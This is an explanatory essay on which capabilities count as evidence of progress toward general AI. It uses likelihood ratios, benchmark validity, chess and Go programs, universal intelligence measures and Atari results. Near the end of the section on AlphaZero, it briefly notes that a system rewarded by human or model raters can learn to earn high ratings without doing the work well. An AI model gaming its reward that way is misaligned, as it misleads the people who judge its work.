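# Which Capabilities Count as Evidence of Progress Toward General AI

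## What makes a capability evidence of general intelligence

The British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and he ended the paper by considering which fields to start with. One option was a very abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English, much as adults teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both.

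In 1950, Turing suggested chess and conversation as places to begin work on machine intelligence, and researchers tried both. He was not asking what success at either would prove, but researchers and journalists soon treated both as signs of progress toward general intelligence. The list of candidate signs has grown a good deal since then, and people still disagree about how much a given achievement shows, even when they agree about what the machine did.

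Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Researchers and companies use stricter and looser definitions, so the meaning of a claim that AGI is near depends on the speaker's definition. A marker is a capability, such as understanding English, whose achievement people take as evidence of progress toward general intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a file of reading questions with an answer key, which researchers use to compare systems. Somebody has to argue that a high score on those questions shows an understanding of English.

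That argument must establish what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) criticized researchers for naming benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, as with the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Such tests covered only very limited versions of the skills in their names. On many of them, a machine could also succeed without the skill by using shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the data that lead to the right answer. By 2021, the best machines had beaten the human scores on several of these tests, and headlines had announced that computers were overtaking people at reading.

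Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when test items, or close copies, appear in a system's training data, so that the system may score well from memory. High scores on a saturated benchmark do not show whether the systems have acquired the ability it was meant to test or have found another way to score well.

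### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

A capability is evidence of general intelligence to the extent that a general system is more likely to have it than a system that is not general. Statisticians write this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(capability, if the system is general) ÷ P(capability, if the system is not general)

The denominator of the ratio is the probability that a system without general intelligence has the capability. This probability is high when the capability has easy narrow routes, which are ways of achieving it without general intelligence. The ratio is then close to 1, and a success is almost no evidence that the system is general. To use the ratio, an observer multiplies it by the prior odds, which are the odds they gave to the system being general before seeing the result.

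Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gives a new system a 10% chance of being general, or odds of 1 to 9. The system then shows an impressive capability, which the observer thinks a general system would have with probability 0.9 and a system without general intelligence with probability 0.05. The ratio of these probabilities is 18, so the odds become 18 to 9, and the probability that the system is general rises to about 67%.

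Now suppose that someone publishes a narrow route to the same capability. The observer raises the bottom figure of the ratio from 0.05 to 0.6 and recalculates from the same 10%. The ratio is now 1.5, the odds are 1.5 to 9, and the probability is about 14%. The machine and its performance have not changed, but the observer has learned that there was another way to achieve the capability.

| Illustrative case | If general | If not general | Ratio for a success | Chance of being general after a success | Chance of being general after a failure |
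|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No narrow route known | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 67% | 1.2% |
| Narrow route known | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |

Once a narrow route is known, a success barely changes the observer's original 10% estimate, but a failure still lowers it to under 3%, as the last column shows. A marker can therefore lose nearly all its value as evidence for general intelligence when a system succeeds, yet keep most of its value as evidence against it when a system fails.

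In the example, the observer knows only that a narrow route exists, not whether this system took it. If engineers inspect the system and find that it did, its success is no evidence that it is general, and the observer's estimate returns to 10% or lower.

Several markers together can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if the narrow routes to them are unrelated. Two such successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, would take the same observer from 10% to about 97%. If a single trick delivers both capabilities, the second success adds nothing. A long list of passed tests may therefore be weaker evidence than its length suggests.

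Most of the disagreement is about how likely a machine without general intelligence is to have the capability, and people tend to estimate this from what they know about humans. A person who does well on an intelligence test can usually do many other things too, but the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that this does not hold for machines. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Mitchell quotes the remark to support a broader point, that people are largely unaware of how complex their own easiest mental feats are. How hard a task is for people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine without general intelligence.

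The history of the Logic Theorist shows how a capability can become weaker evidence of general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) recounted this history in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a critical survey for the RAND Corporation. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the program to prove theorems by trial and error, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide the search. In 1957 it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Simon came to believe that such heuristics are the core of human problem solving, which would make the result look like evidence of general intelligence. But the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. After that, a program's ability to prove those theorems gave little reason to think it worked as people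 do, and even less reason to think it was general.

### Necessary, sufficient, or a step on the way

People who call a capability a marker of general intelligence may be making any of three claims, and they often switch between them without noticing.

People who call a capability evidence of general intelligence may mean that no system could be general without it. The numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a general system has the capability, is then close to 1, so failure is strong evidence that a system is not general. Success may be only weak evidence of generality, because narrow systems can succeed too. For example, arithmetic is among the cognitive tasks that people can do, so a machine that could not do it would fall short of AGI, but a pocket calculator does it very well.

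People who call a capability evidence of general intelligence may mean that it is sufficient, so that any system that has it is general. This is a strong claim, because it requires that a narrow system have almost no chance of having the capability. Researchers informally call a task "AI-complete" if they believe that only a general intelligence could do it, and they once put computer vision in this class. Turing similarly treated success in his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He granted that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person and so play badly, but he saw no need to worry about that objection if a machine played well.

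Or they may mean that the capability is a step toward general intelligence, in that the methods behind it will lead there with further work. This claim is more about a line of research than about the system itself, which may still be far from general. A capability can also be necessary for general intelligence even if the method that produced it won't lead there. The calculator is again an example, since nobody expects better calculators to lead to AGI.

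Step claims are the most popular of the three, but they are also the hardest to check because the evidence for them does not exist yet.

### The first-step fallacy

In 1958, based on early programs for logic and chess, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" separated existing programs from the problem-solving power they wanted. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus adopted the term, and Mitchell quotes his definition. The fallacy is to assume that all work on machine intelligence, from the earliest programs on, lies on a single path to AI, so that even a trivial improvement to a program brings AI closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

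*Programs with Common Sense*, a 1959 paper by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, set out a general programme and worked through one simple example. Bar-Hillel called the gap between the programme and its execution enormous, and said he still needed persuading that McCarthy had taken even the first step across it. *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012) reproduces his comments.

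Dreyfus had seen early success lead to false optimism in machine translation. Researchers built a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and many of them came to feel that a full translation system was close. Dreyfus reports that five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on the research over the next ten years. He quotes Bar-Hillel's diagnosis that the problems already solved were many but "just the simplest ones", and that the few remaining ones were very hard. The same thing happened with theorem proving. Herbert Gelernter's program proved some elementary geometry theorems in 1959, and in 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly an expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1965, Dreyfus reported that the prediction had failed completely.

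Researchers solve the easy problems first, and a dead-end method can often solve those too. Early success is therefore about as likely if a method is a dead end as if it leads to general intelligence. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so early success is weak evidence for either hypothesis.

In 2021 Mitchell described four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI, the first being that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples show how little the language used to describe new systems had changed. Commentators hailed Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, was described as a step toward general intelligence.

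This objection correctly rejects a bad inference, but it does not rule out any particular capability as a step toward general AI. Some early successes do lead to further progress. The best reason to think a method will extend to harder and different problems is that it has already begun to do so. The three examples differ on this test. OpenAI built its later models by enlarging and further training systems of the same kind as GPT-3, and they acquired many abilities that GPT-3 lacked. Deep Blue led to nothing comparable. This gives some support to the claim about GPT-3, although it does not establish that the same approach will lead to general AI.

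A stalled field should not count for too much either. Dreyfus argued from the difficulties of the early 1960s that whole areas of intelligent activity were beyond digital computers and would need an entirely different sort of machine. Seymour Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), was subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Dreyfus had found "the most unequivocal failure" in translation, but by 2021 Mitchell, no enthusiast, could list translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, and those machines were digital computers. Programs written with the methods and hardware of 1965 would probably have stalled whether or not the goal was reachable, so the stall was weak evidence, for much the same reason that the early successes were.

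### The AI effect and moving the goalposts

People who work in AI complain about the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once machines can do it. A well-known quip, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Reading printed characters and recognizing speech were once central problems of the field, but most people now regard them as ordinary software.

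Turing described something similar before much AI existed. He wrote that when we can explain an operation of the mind in purely mechanical terms, we say it is not the real mind but a skin to strip off, like the skin of an onion. We then find another skin underneath and strip that off too. He asked whether we ever reach the real mind this way, or only a last skin with nothing in it. He classed this analogy among "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not offer it as a proof.

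One side suspects the other of calling every trick a breakthrough, and the other replies that its critics dismiss all real progress. Either side may be right in a given case. The likelihood ratio helps to sort the cases, because a critic who starts giving a capability less weight as evidence must say which of the ratio's two probabilities has changed and why.

Downgrading is reasonable when the critic has learned something that raises the bottom figure. Wang's program is one example. Finding that test questions had leaked into the training data would be another, as would showing that a system still picks the right answers without the passage the questions are about. In each case the critic can describe the narrow route, and other people can check whether it works.

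A critic moves the goalposts by concluding that a task did not require intelligence only because a machine has done it. If the critic reasons this way about every task, no result could count as evidence of intelligence, even on a task the critic had previously called a marker of it.

Whether to downgrade a capability as evidence of general intelligence depends on whether the mechanism behind it would be useful outside the task. A mechanical explanation is not enough to justify the downgrade, because every computer program has one, and a program with general intelligence would too. For example, a procedure that only proves theorems of elementary logic is narrow. If it could also learn to do the accounts, plan a journey and follow a joke, an engineer's explanation of how it works would not make it narrow.

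Not everyone who remains unconvinced is moving the goalposts. If the prior in the earlier example is 0.1% instead of 10%, with the same likelihood ratio of 18, a success raises the probability to only about 1.8%. A sceptic who starts from that prior can agree that the test is a good one, accept the result, revise upward by a large factor and still think that the system is almost certainly not general. Others may dispute the 0.1% prior, but the sceptic has not changed the value of the test after seeing the result.

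Enthusiasts can cheat the other way, by keeping the probability that a system without general intelligence passes at 0.05 long after someone has demonstrated a narrow route. Both sides can avoid this by writing down the two probabilities before the machine takes the test, along with the easiest way a system without general intelligence might pass. People rarely do this, so arguments about old markers tend to be about what everyone supposedly believed beforehand.

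## Mastery of one game: chess and Go

Newell, Shaw and Simon began working on chess programs soon after writing the Logic Theorist. In a 1958 paper on the subject, they called chess the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. Strong human players plan, recognize patterns and learn from their losses, and nobody could see how a machine could play well without doing the same.

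General intelligence doesn't require beating the world champion at chess or Go, since nearly everyone alive would lose. A win could therefore count as evidence of progress toward general AI only if just a general system could achieve it, or if it was a step toward building one.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held the first view. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that any program able to beat every human player at chess would be generally intelligent. Such a program, he thought, would be as moody as a person and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

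In a talk published as *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) credited the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod with the phrase "Chess is the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence". Kronrod may have used it to placate physicists who resented the computer time he used for a chess match. Geneticists study Drosophila, the fruit fly, to learn about genetics rather than to improve the flies, and they chose it because it breeds in two weeks and thousands fit in a bottle. On this view, a chess program is valuable for what researchers learn from it about intelligence in general, so a win from which they learn nothing has very little value.

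### How Deep Blue chose a move

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. In May 1997 an improved version beat him 3½ to 2½. It chose its moves by combining three techniques.

The first was tree search. From the current position, the program generated its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on. The resulting tree of possible games was far too large to follow to the end.

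The program therefore scored the positions at the ends of the branches with a formula called an evaluation function. IBM's engineers built it by hand, encoding considerations from chess books and adding terms to cover the known weaknesses of computer players. The program then worked backward through the tree using minimax, the rule that each side picks the move with the best score for itself.

The third technique, alpha-beta pruning, let the program skip branches that could not change its choice of move. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at least 0.3 of a pawn ahead. It starts on move B and finds that one reply leaves it two pawns behind. Move B is therefore worse than A whatever the other replies lead to, so the program can skip them.

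Alpha-beta pruning can greatly reduce the number of positions a chess program has to examine. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, a review in *Science* just after the match, put the number of moves in a chess position at about 40. Looking ahead four moves by each side then means 40⁸ final positions, or about 6.6 trillion. Deep Blue, a 30-node supercomputer with 16 special chess chips per node, examined about 200 million positions a second, so this search would take it about nine hours. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta pruning cuts the count to 2 × 40⁴ − 1, or about 5.1 million, which takes a fortieth of a second. Real programs don't always try the best move first, but good guesses give them much of the benefit.

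Nothing in this procedure is useful outside chess except the general idea of searching a tree. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could only produce a next move "of extraordinary quality". It could not answer elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

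Hofstadter's guess implied that a system without general intelligence had almost no chance of beating everyone at chess. Deep Blue did so without general intelligence. Its engineers had designed it specifically to play chess, so its victory was no evidence that it was general.

Davis thought Hofstadter was right about a deeper point, the importance of being able to step outside a system and reason about it. Kasparov had done this to win in 1996, when he found the program's weaknesses and steered the games toward them. Davis added that the point would hold even if a later program beat people who tried the same thing. He may well be right about the value of abstraction, but defending Hofstadter this way means giving up chess as the test of that ability.

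Some well-placed observers, including Kasparov, saw intelligence in the machine. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called its pawn sacrifice in the first game of their 1996 match "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov would have made the sacrifice on instinct because he could see no forced way to win the pawn back, but a program that searches far enough to find one will play the same move without instinct.

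Simon also called what Deep Blue did thinking, according to *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a February 1996 New York Times report that ran in The Spokesman-Review. He argued that Deep Blue combined brute calculation with selectivity, a sense of where to look, and that people do the same in different proportions. He admitted that he had not expected brute force to bring a computer level with people. In 1957 he had predicted a computer champion within a decade, and he had helped write a program that tried to imitate a grandmaster's thought. The philosopher John Searle disagreed in the same report. He said that chess is mathematically trivial, because both players see everything and every position has a best move, and that Deep Blue mattered no more than a pocket calculator.

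Simon and Searle were arguing about the word "thinking", but who was right matters little for this marker, because a machine could think about chess and nothing else. McDermott (1997) took roughly this position in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, defending Deep Blue as a little bit intelligent in a very narrow area. A year earlier he had told his students that computers were many years from challenging the best players, which suggests that even a specialist can badly misjudge how hard a task is for a narrow machine.

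### Racing flies

Even if chess failed as a test of progress toward general AI, it might still have been useful for research, as fruit flies were for genetics. McCarthy thought the field had wasted most of that opportunity. He wrote in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race. There would be some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

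McCarthy named three habits of human players that programs would need for harder problems. First, people discard most moves without examining them. Early programs did this too, but programmers largely gave it up about 1969, because the programs sometimes discarded good moves and computers had become fast enough to check everything. McCarthy had heard that Deep Blue still did a little of it deep in the tree. Second, people notice when a move is bad for the same reason that a similar move was bad elsewhere. An early Soviet program had a version of this, but later programmers dropped it. Finally, people split a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and think about each part before considering how they interact. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but programs like Deep Blue could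 no longer search deeply.

In his 1989 talk, McCarthy illustrated this complaint with an endgame position from Hans Berliner's 1974 thesis. Berliner thought programs would misplay it because they lacked a long-range plan. McCarthy had entrants in the 1989 computer championship try it, and every program solved it by brute force within twenty seconds. A person solves it by noticing that the white king can walk around the pawns and capture one, while the black king has to stay near another pawn to stop it from becoming a queen. A human player would find the problem no harder if the white king started farther away and the walk took 14 moves instead of 10. McCarthy wanted a theory of how someone can treat that whole walk as one step, which the programs did not provide even though they found the right answer.

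He blamed incentives, saying that most people who wrote chess programs were sportsmen or businessmen, who had little reason to publish how their programs worked. As a remedy, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, so that programs would win through better ideas rather than faster hardware.

In the same 1996 newspaper report, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". This revision was fair, since he could point to how the machine bypassed thinking. He also no longer ranked chess high among creative pursuits, and said that music and literature needed something more. In a later profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*,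 he asks what we can learn from Deep Blue about how Kasparov understands a chessboard, much as McCarthy might have asked.

By 2023 Hofstadter was less calm. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed Kasparov's defeat first among the events that had brought down his belief system, followed by Go programs, translation, and machines that answer hard questions and write poetry. No one had found new evidence that Deep Blue was more intelligent than it had seemed. But a person who has been wrong about chess, then Go, then translation has reason to distrust his next judgment about what a machine cannot do without general intelligence. The chess result is still evidence about human forecasts, even if it is no evidence of how general any machine is.

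### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go was the natural next test because Deep Blue's method worked badly on it. A position can offer up to 361 moves. With perfect move ordering, an eight-move search that takes Deep Blue a fortieth of a second in chess would take nearly three minutes in Go. Programmers also had no good function for evaluating the positions the search reached. McCarthy judged in 1989 that the best Go programs were twenty levels behind the champion, compared with three for the best chess programs, and that catching up would need a totally different kind of research.

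The computer scientist Aske Plaat recounts the stages of the new research in *Learning to Play* (2020). In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of trying every move. This shocked programmers used to minimax, because a skipped move may hide the refutation of a plan. The method worked much better than minimax in Go, but reached only strong amateur level. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then combined it with neural networks, which are mathematical functions that engineers adjust to fit examples. The resulting program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4 games to 1 in Seoul in March 2016. Plaat reports that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

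AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. The policy network took in the board and estimated the probability that a strong player would choose each legal move. DeepMind trained it first on millions of positions from human games, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. It served the same purpose as Deep Blue's evaluation function, but nobody wrote its terms by hand.

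The search tied them together. AlphaGo ran many simulated lines of play from the current position, and at each point in a line it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that took this move, and c is a constant. The second term steers early simulations toward moves with a high P, and it shrinks as a move is simulated more often. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game, and passed the average back up the tree. When time ran out, it played the move it had simulated most often.

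AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned without human games. It started with only the rules and a network that played at random. For each position, the network gave move probabilities and an estimate of the result, which AlphaZero used to guide a tree search as it played itself. DeepMind then trained the network to predict which moves the search had preferred and who had won. Search generally finds better moves than the network does alone, so this training improved the network, which made the next round of search stronger. DeepMind used the same procedure to train separate versions for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and each beat a leading program.

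| | Deep Blue | AlphaGo | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | Rules and chess knowledge | Rules, human games and some Go knowledge | Rules |
| How it judged a position | Hand-built formula | Learned network plus playouts | Learned network |
| What a new game of this type would need | A new formula and new chips | New human games and knowledge | New rules and new training |

McCarthy would have been pleased with part of this. AlphaZero examined roughly 60,000 chess positions a second, less than 1/3,000 as many as Deep Blue, because it used its network to choose which moves to explore. This was a return to selective search, with learned judgment in place of the programmers' rules. The heavy computation came earlier, in training, when DeepMind used thousands of specialized processors to generate the practice games. McCarthy had also written that splitting the board into parts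 was absolutely necessary for Go, but no one programmed AlphaGo to do it. Its networks may have learned something similar, though the engineers did not first have to work out how people do it.

In an editorial on AlphaZero, Kasparov returned to the comparison of chess to the fruit fly and wrote that chess was still a laboratory of cognition, even though machines dominated it. By then a phone app could be stronger than Deep Blue.

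### The score and the method

The strongest defence of games as a marker of progress starts from the difference between how Deep Blue and AlphaZero were made. A score shows only how well one system plays, so AlphaZero's chess score is no better evidence of general intelligence than Deep Blue's. AlphaZero's trained chess network could not play Go and, like Deep Blue, could not explain checkmate. But a method for making systems can be more general than any system it has produced so far. On this defence, AlphaZero was evidence of progress because one learning procedure, given three sets of rules, mastered three games that had each taken specialists decades.

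Treating mastery of one game as progress toward general AI commits the first-step fallacy unless the method has already begun to work on other problems. Deep Blue's chess method never carried over even to Go. AlphaZero's method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but these games are closely related. Each has two players, complete information, exact rules and a definite result, and a computer can play millions of practice games at no risk. Most problems people face lack several of these features. AlphaZero's success at all three games was therefore good evidence of a general method for board games, but much weaker evidence of a method for everything else.

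At the time, many people drew broader conclusions from AlphaGo. Andrew Ng's *AGI Progress Report* lists it with IBM's quiz-playing Watson as systems whose technology some people had thought more capable than it was. Ng was right about the finished systems, but the methods behind them had different later histories.

The developers of Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, added a neural network to evaluate positions in 2020 and later removed the handwritten evaluation formula altogether. In 2024 DeepMind combined AlphaZero's learning algorithm with a language model to train AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. This is the best direct evidence for the defence, because writing proofs is very different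 from playing a board game.

The link to mainstream language models is looser. Their developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The idea is decades older than AlphaGo, but AlphaGo and AlphaZero showed how much it could achieve. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a language model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers, without first showing it worked solutions. Its accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried AlphaZero's other main component, a tree search guided by a value network, but reported that it could not make this work at scale. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, and it proved hard to train a value network that could reliably judge half-finished reasoning.

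R1-Zero began as a language model that had already learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, and most of its breadth came from there. AlphaZero's most striking feature, learning without human examples, is the one that has carried over least to language models. That may still change. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that if developers run short of good data, systems may be able to train on data from their own activity in simulations and the real world.

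So the defence is partly right. The method was better evidence than the score, and AlphaZero was a good reason to expect more from reinforcement learning in 2017. There is much less support for the conclusion that self-play alone would lead to general intelligence. Even the successes depend on an easy, reliable way to check the result, which Go has and most work lacks. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests. For an essay or a business plan, developers have to base the reward on the judgment of human raters or another model, and a system can learn to get high ratings from either without doing the work well.

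## Competence across many games

Deep Blue could play only chess, so a natural proposal is to test systems on many different games, including games their designers did not prepare them for. On this view, competence across all these games is the sign of general intelligence, and mastery of any one game counts for little. Engineers can find a narrow method for one game, but they would need a hundred such methods for a hundred games, unless the games are so similar that one method works for all of them.

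### A formula for breadth

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this idea into a mathematical definition. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter is a theorist of idealized learning machines. Informally, they took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a numerical reward. Chess against a fixed opponent, with a reward for winning, is one environment. The formal version is

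universal intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which can never exceed 1. K is the environment's complexity in bits, meaning the length of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Simple environments count more because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter regarded following this principle as part of being intelligent, and wanted a measure that rewards it.

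To keep the sum short, this example has only three environments. The specialist below is perfect in the most complex one and useless in the other two, while the generalist is mediocre in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | **about 0.004** | **about 0.08** |

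The generalist scores about twenty times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly ranked Deep Blue, which can only play chess, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. The simple program ranks higher because it can exploit basic regularities in many environments.

But the formula doesn't reward breadth in itself. An agent that scores 1 in the 3-bit environment and 0 in the other two gets 0.125, more than the generalist gets. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection to the full measure, noting that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

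Nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Finding K for an environment requires ruling out every program shorter than the shortest one known. Some of those programs may run forever, and no general procedure can determine which ones will stop. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition, and left practical tests for later work.

A more serious problem is that K depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer used to measure program length. Switching machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This matters little for very complex environments, but it can reverse a ranking. If the three environments took 6, 7 and 2 bits on another machine, the specialist would score 0.25 and the generalist about 0.14.

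Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any policy a computer can follow, however foolish, some reference machine puts its score close to the maximum. One of their constructions gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from the chosen policy. They also proved that AIXI, a theoretical agent that is optimal for one reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". The 2007 paper said the choice among simple machines should matter little for highly intelligent agents, and the 2015 proofs don't refute that, since they use contrived machines. But no one has found a principled way to choose the right machine.

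Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical version of this measure. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, used each as an environment, discarded those that ran too long, and averaged an agent's rewards over the rest. Short programs come up more often in random sampling, so simple environments automatically get more weight. They pointed out that a language suited to lists or logical rules would favour agents that handle those well. Running the programs on a machine that resembled the real world would make the test more relevant to it, but such a machine would be much harder to build.

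Somebody therefore has to decide which environments matter. Most researchers who wanted to test breadth have left that to people who design games.

### General game playing and Atari

In the 1960s, the French researcher Jacques Pitrat wrote a program that could in theory play any chess-like game from a description of its rules. From 2005 to 2016, the main American AI conference held an annual competition in general game playing. Each program received the rules of several games in a formal language and had to play them without its programmers' help.

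Entrants therefore played unfamiliar games at the first attempt, as the breadth proposal requires. However, exact rules in a formal language let a program simulate the game and so search through possible moves. Several winners relied on a single technique, Monte Carlo tree search, across many games. AlphaGo later used it too.

Video games removed that route because programs were not given the rules. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf et al., 2012) introduced software that connects a learning program to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen image and chooses among 18 joystick actions to try to raise its score. Bellemare and colleagues wanted varied, interesting games made by independent designers, so that researchers could not shape the tests to suit their own methods.

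They also proposed that researchers tune a method on a few games and then test it on others. They tuned on five games and tested on 50 more. One method did reasonably well on the first five and much worse on the rest, which is the kind of failure the split was meant to catch. Although the researchers had not tuned on the test games, the program practised each one for 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes, or as much as 17 days of continuous play, before its score counted. Because research groups were using the software in such different ways, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) surveyed their methods and raised concerns about how they evaluated their programs.

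Researchers came to compare programs on 57 Atari games, using a scale where random play scores 0% and a human baseline scores 100%. A program can have a high average on this scale and still play some games badly. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns without being told the rules, averaged over 5,600%. It scored 27,469% on the shooting game Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture.

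DeepMind's Agent57 was the first learning program to beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) also reported averages with every score capped at 100% of the human baseline. The capped average is a better measure of breadth because a huge score on one game cannot make up for failure on another. Agent57 averaged 100% with the cap and MuZero averaged 90%, although MuZero had the higher average without it.

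Agent57 needed up to 5 billion frames of play per game, about two and a half years at the console's normal speed, to pass the baseline on 51 games. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or 41 years. Skiing gives a reward only at the end of the run, based on the time taken plus five seconds for each missed gate, so the program has to work out which of many earlier moves added to its time. Two years later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) described an agent that beat the baseline on every game within 390 million frames, or about 75 days.

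The human baseline was modest on many games. For most of them it came from a professional tester with about two hours of practice, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledged that it might understate what people can do. Skiing was an exception, because the best possible score is only about 8% better than the human one on the same scale.

### Practice and first attempts

DeepMind trained a separate copy of Agent57 for each of the 57 games, using the same algorithm and settings. As with AlphaZero, the learning method worked across different games, but each trained copy could play only one well. The copy that learned Skiing couldn't play Venture, and none of the copies could have played a 58th game well without new training.

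Learning a single harder game could take far more practice than any professional player has had. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of continuous play. It then played against other versions of itself for, by one estimate, 60,000 years of game time.

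Playing a new game well at the first attempt is better evidence of general intelligence than learning a game through long practice. A standard learning algorithm with enough computing power can often learn a game through practice, but to play a new one at the first attempt, a system must use what it learned elsewhere. Most work is also more like a first attempt than like Atari, since nobody can practice a negotiation or a repair job for 41 years without consequences.

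Comparing hours of practice directly is somewhat unfair, because someone who tries Skiing for the first time already knows what a slope is and probably guesses that the flags are gates, while Agent57 started with no such knowledge. Its slow start therefore doesn't prove that its learning algorithm was thousands of times worse than a person's. But bringing outside knowledge to a new game is part of the ability in question.

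### AI GameStore

Language models have outside knowledge, so researchers can test them on games without training them on each one first. In *AI GAMESTORE* (February 2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues proposed measuring general intelligence by how well a system learns to play any game that people might design and enjoy, compared with people who have had the same amount of play. Legg and Hutter's measure instead weights environments by program length, which gives most of the weight to games nobody would make or enjoy. Ying and colleagues argue that people design games as miniature versions of real activities, so human games as a whole require the skills people need in life.

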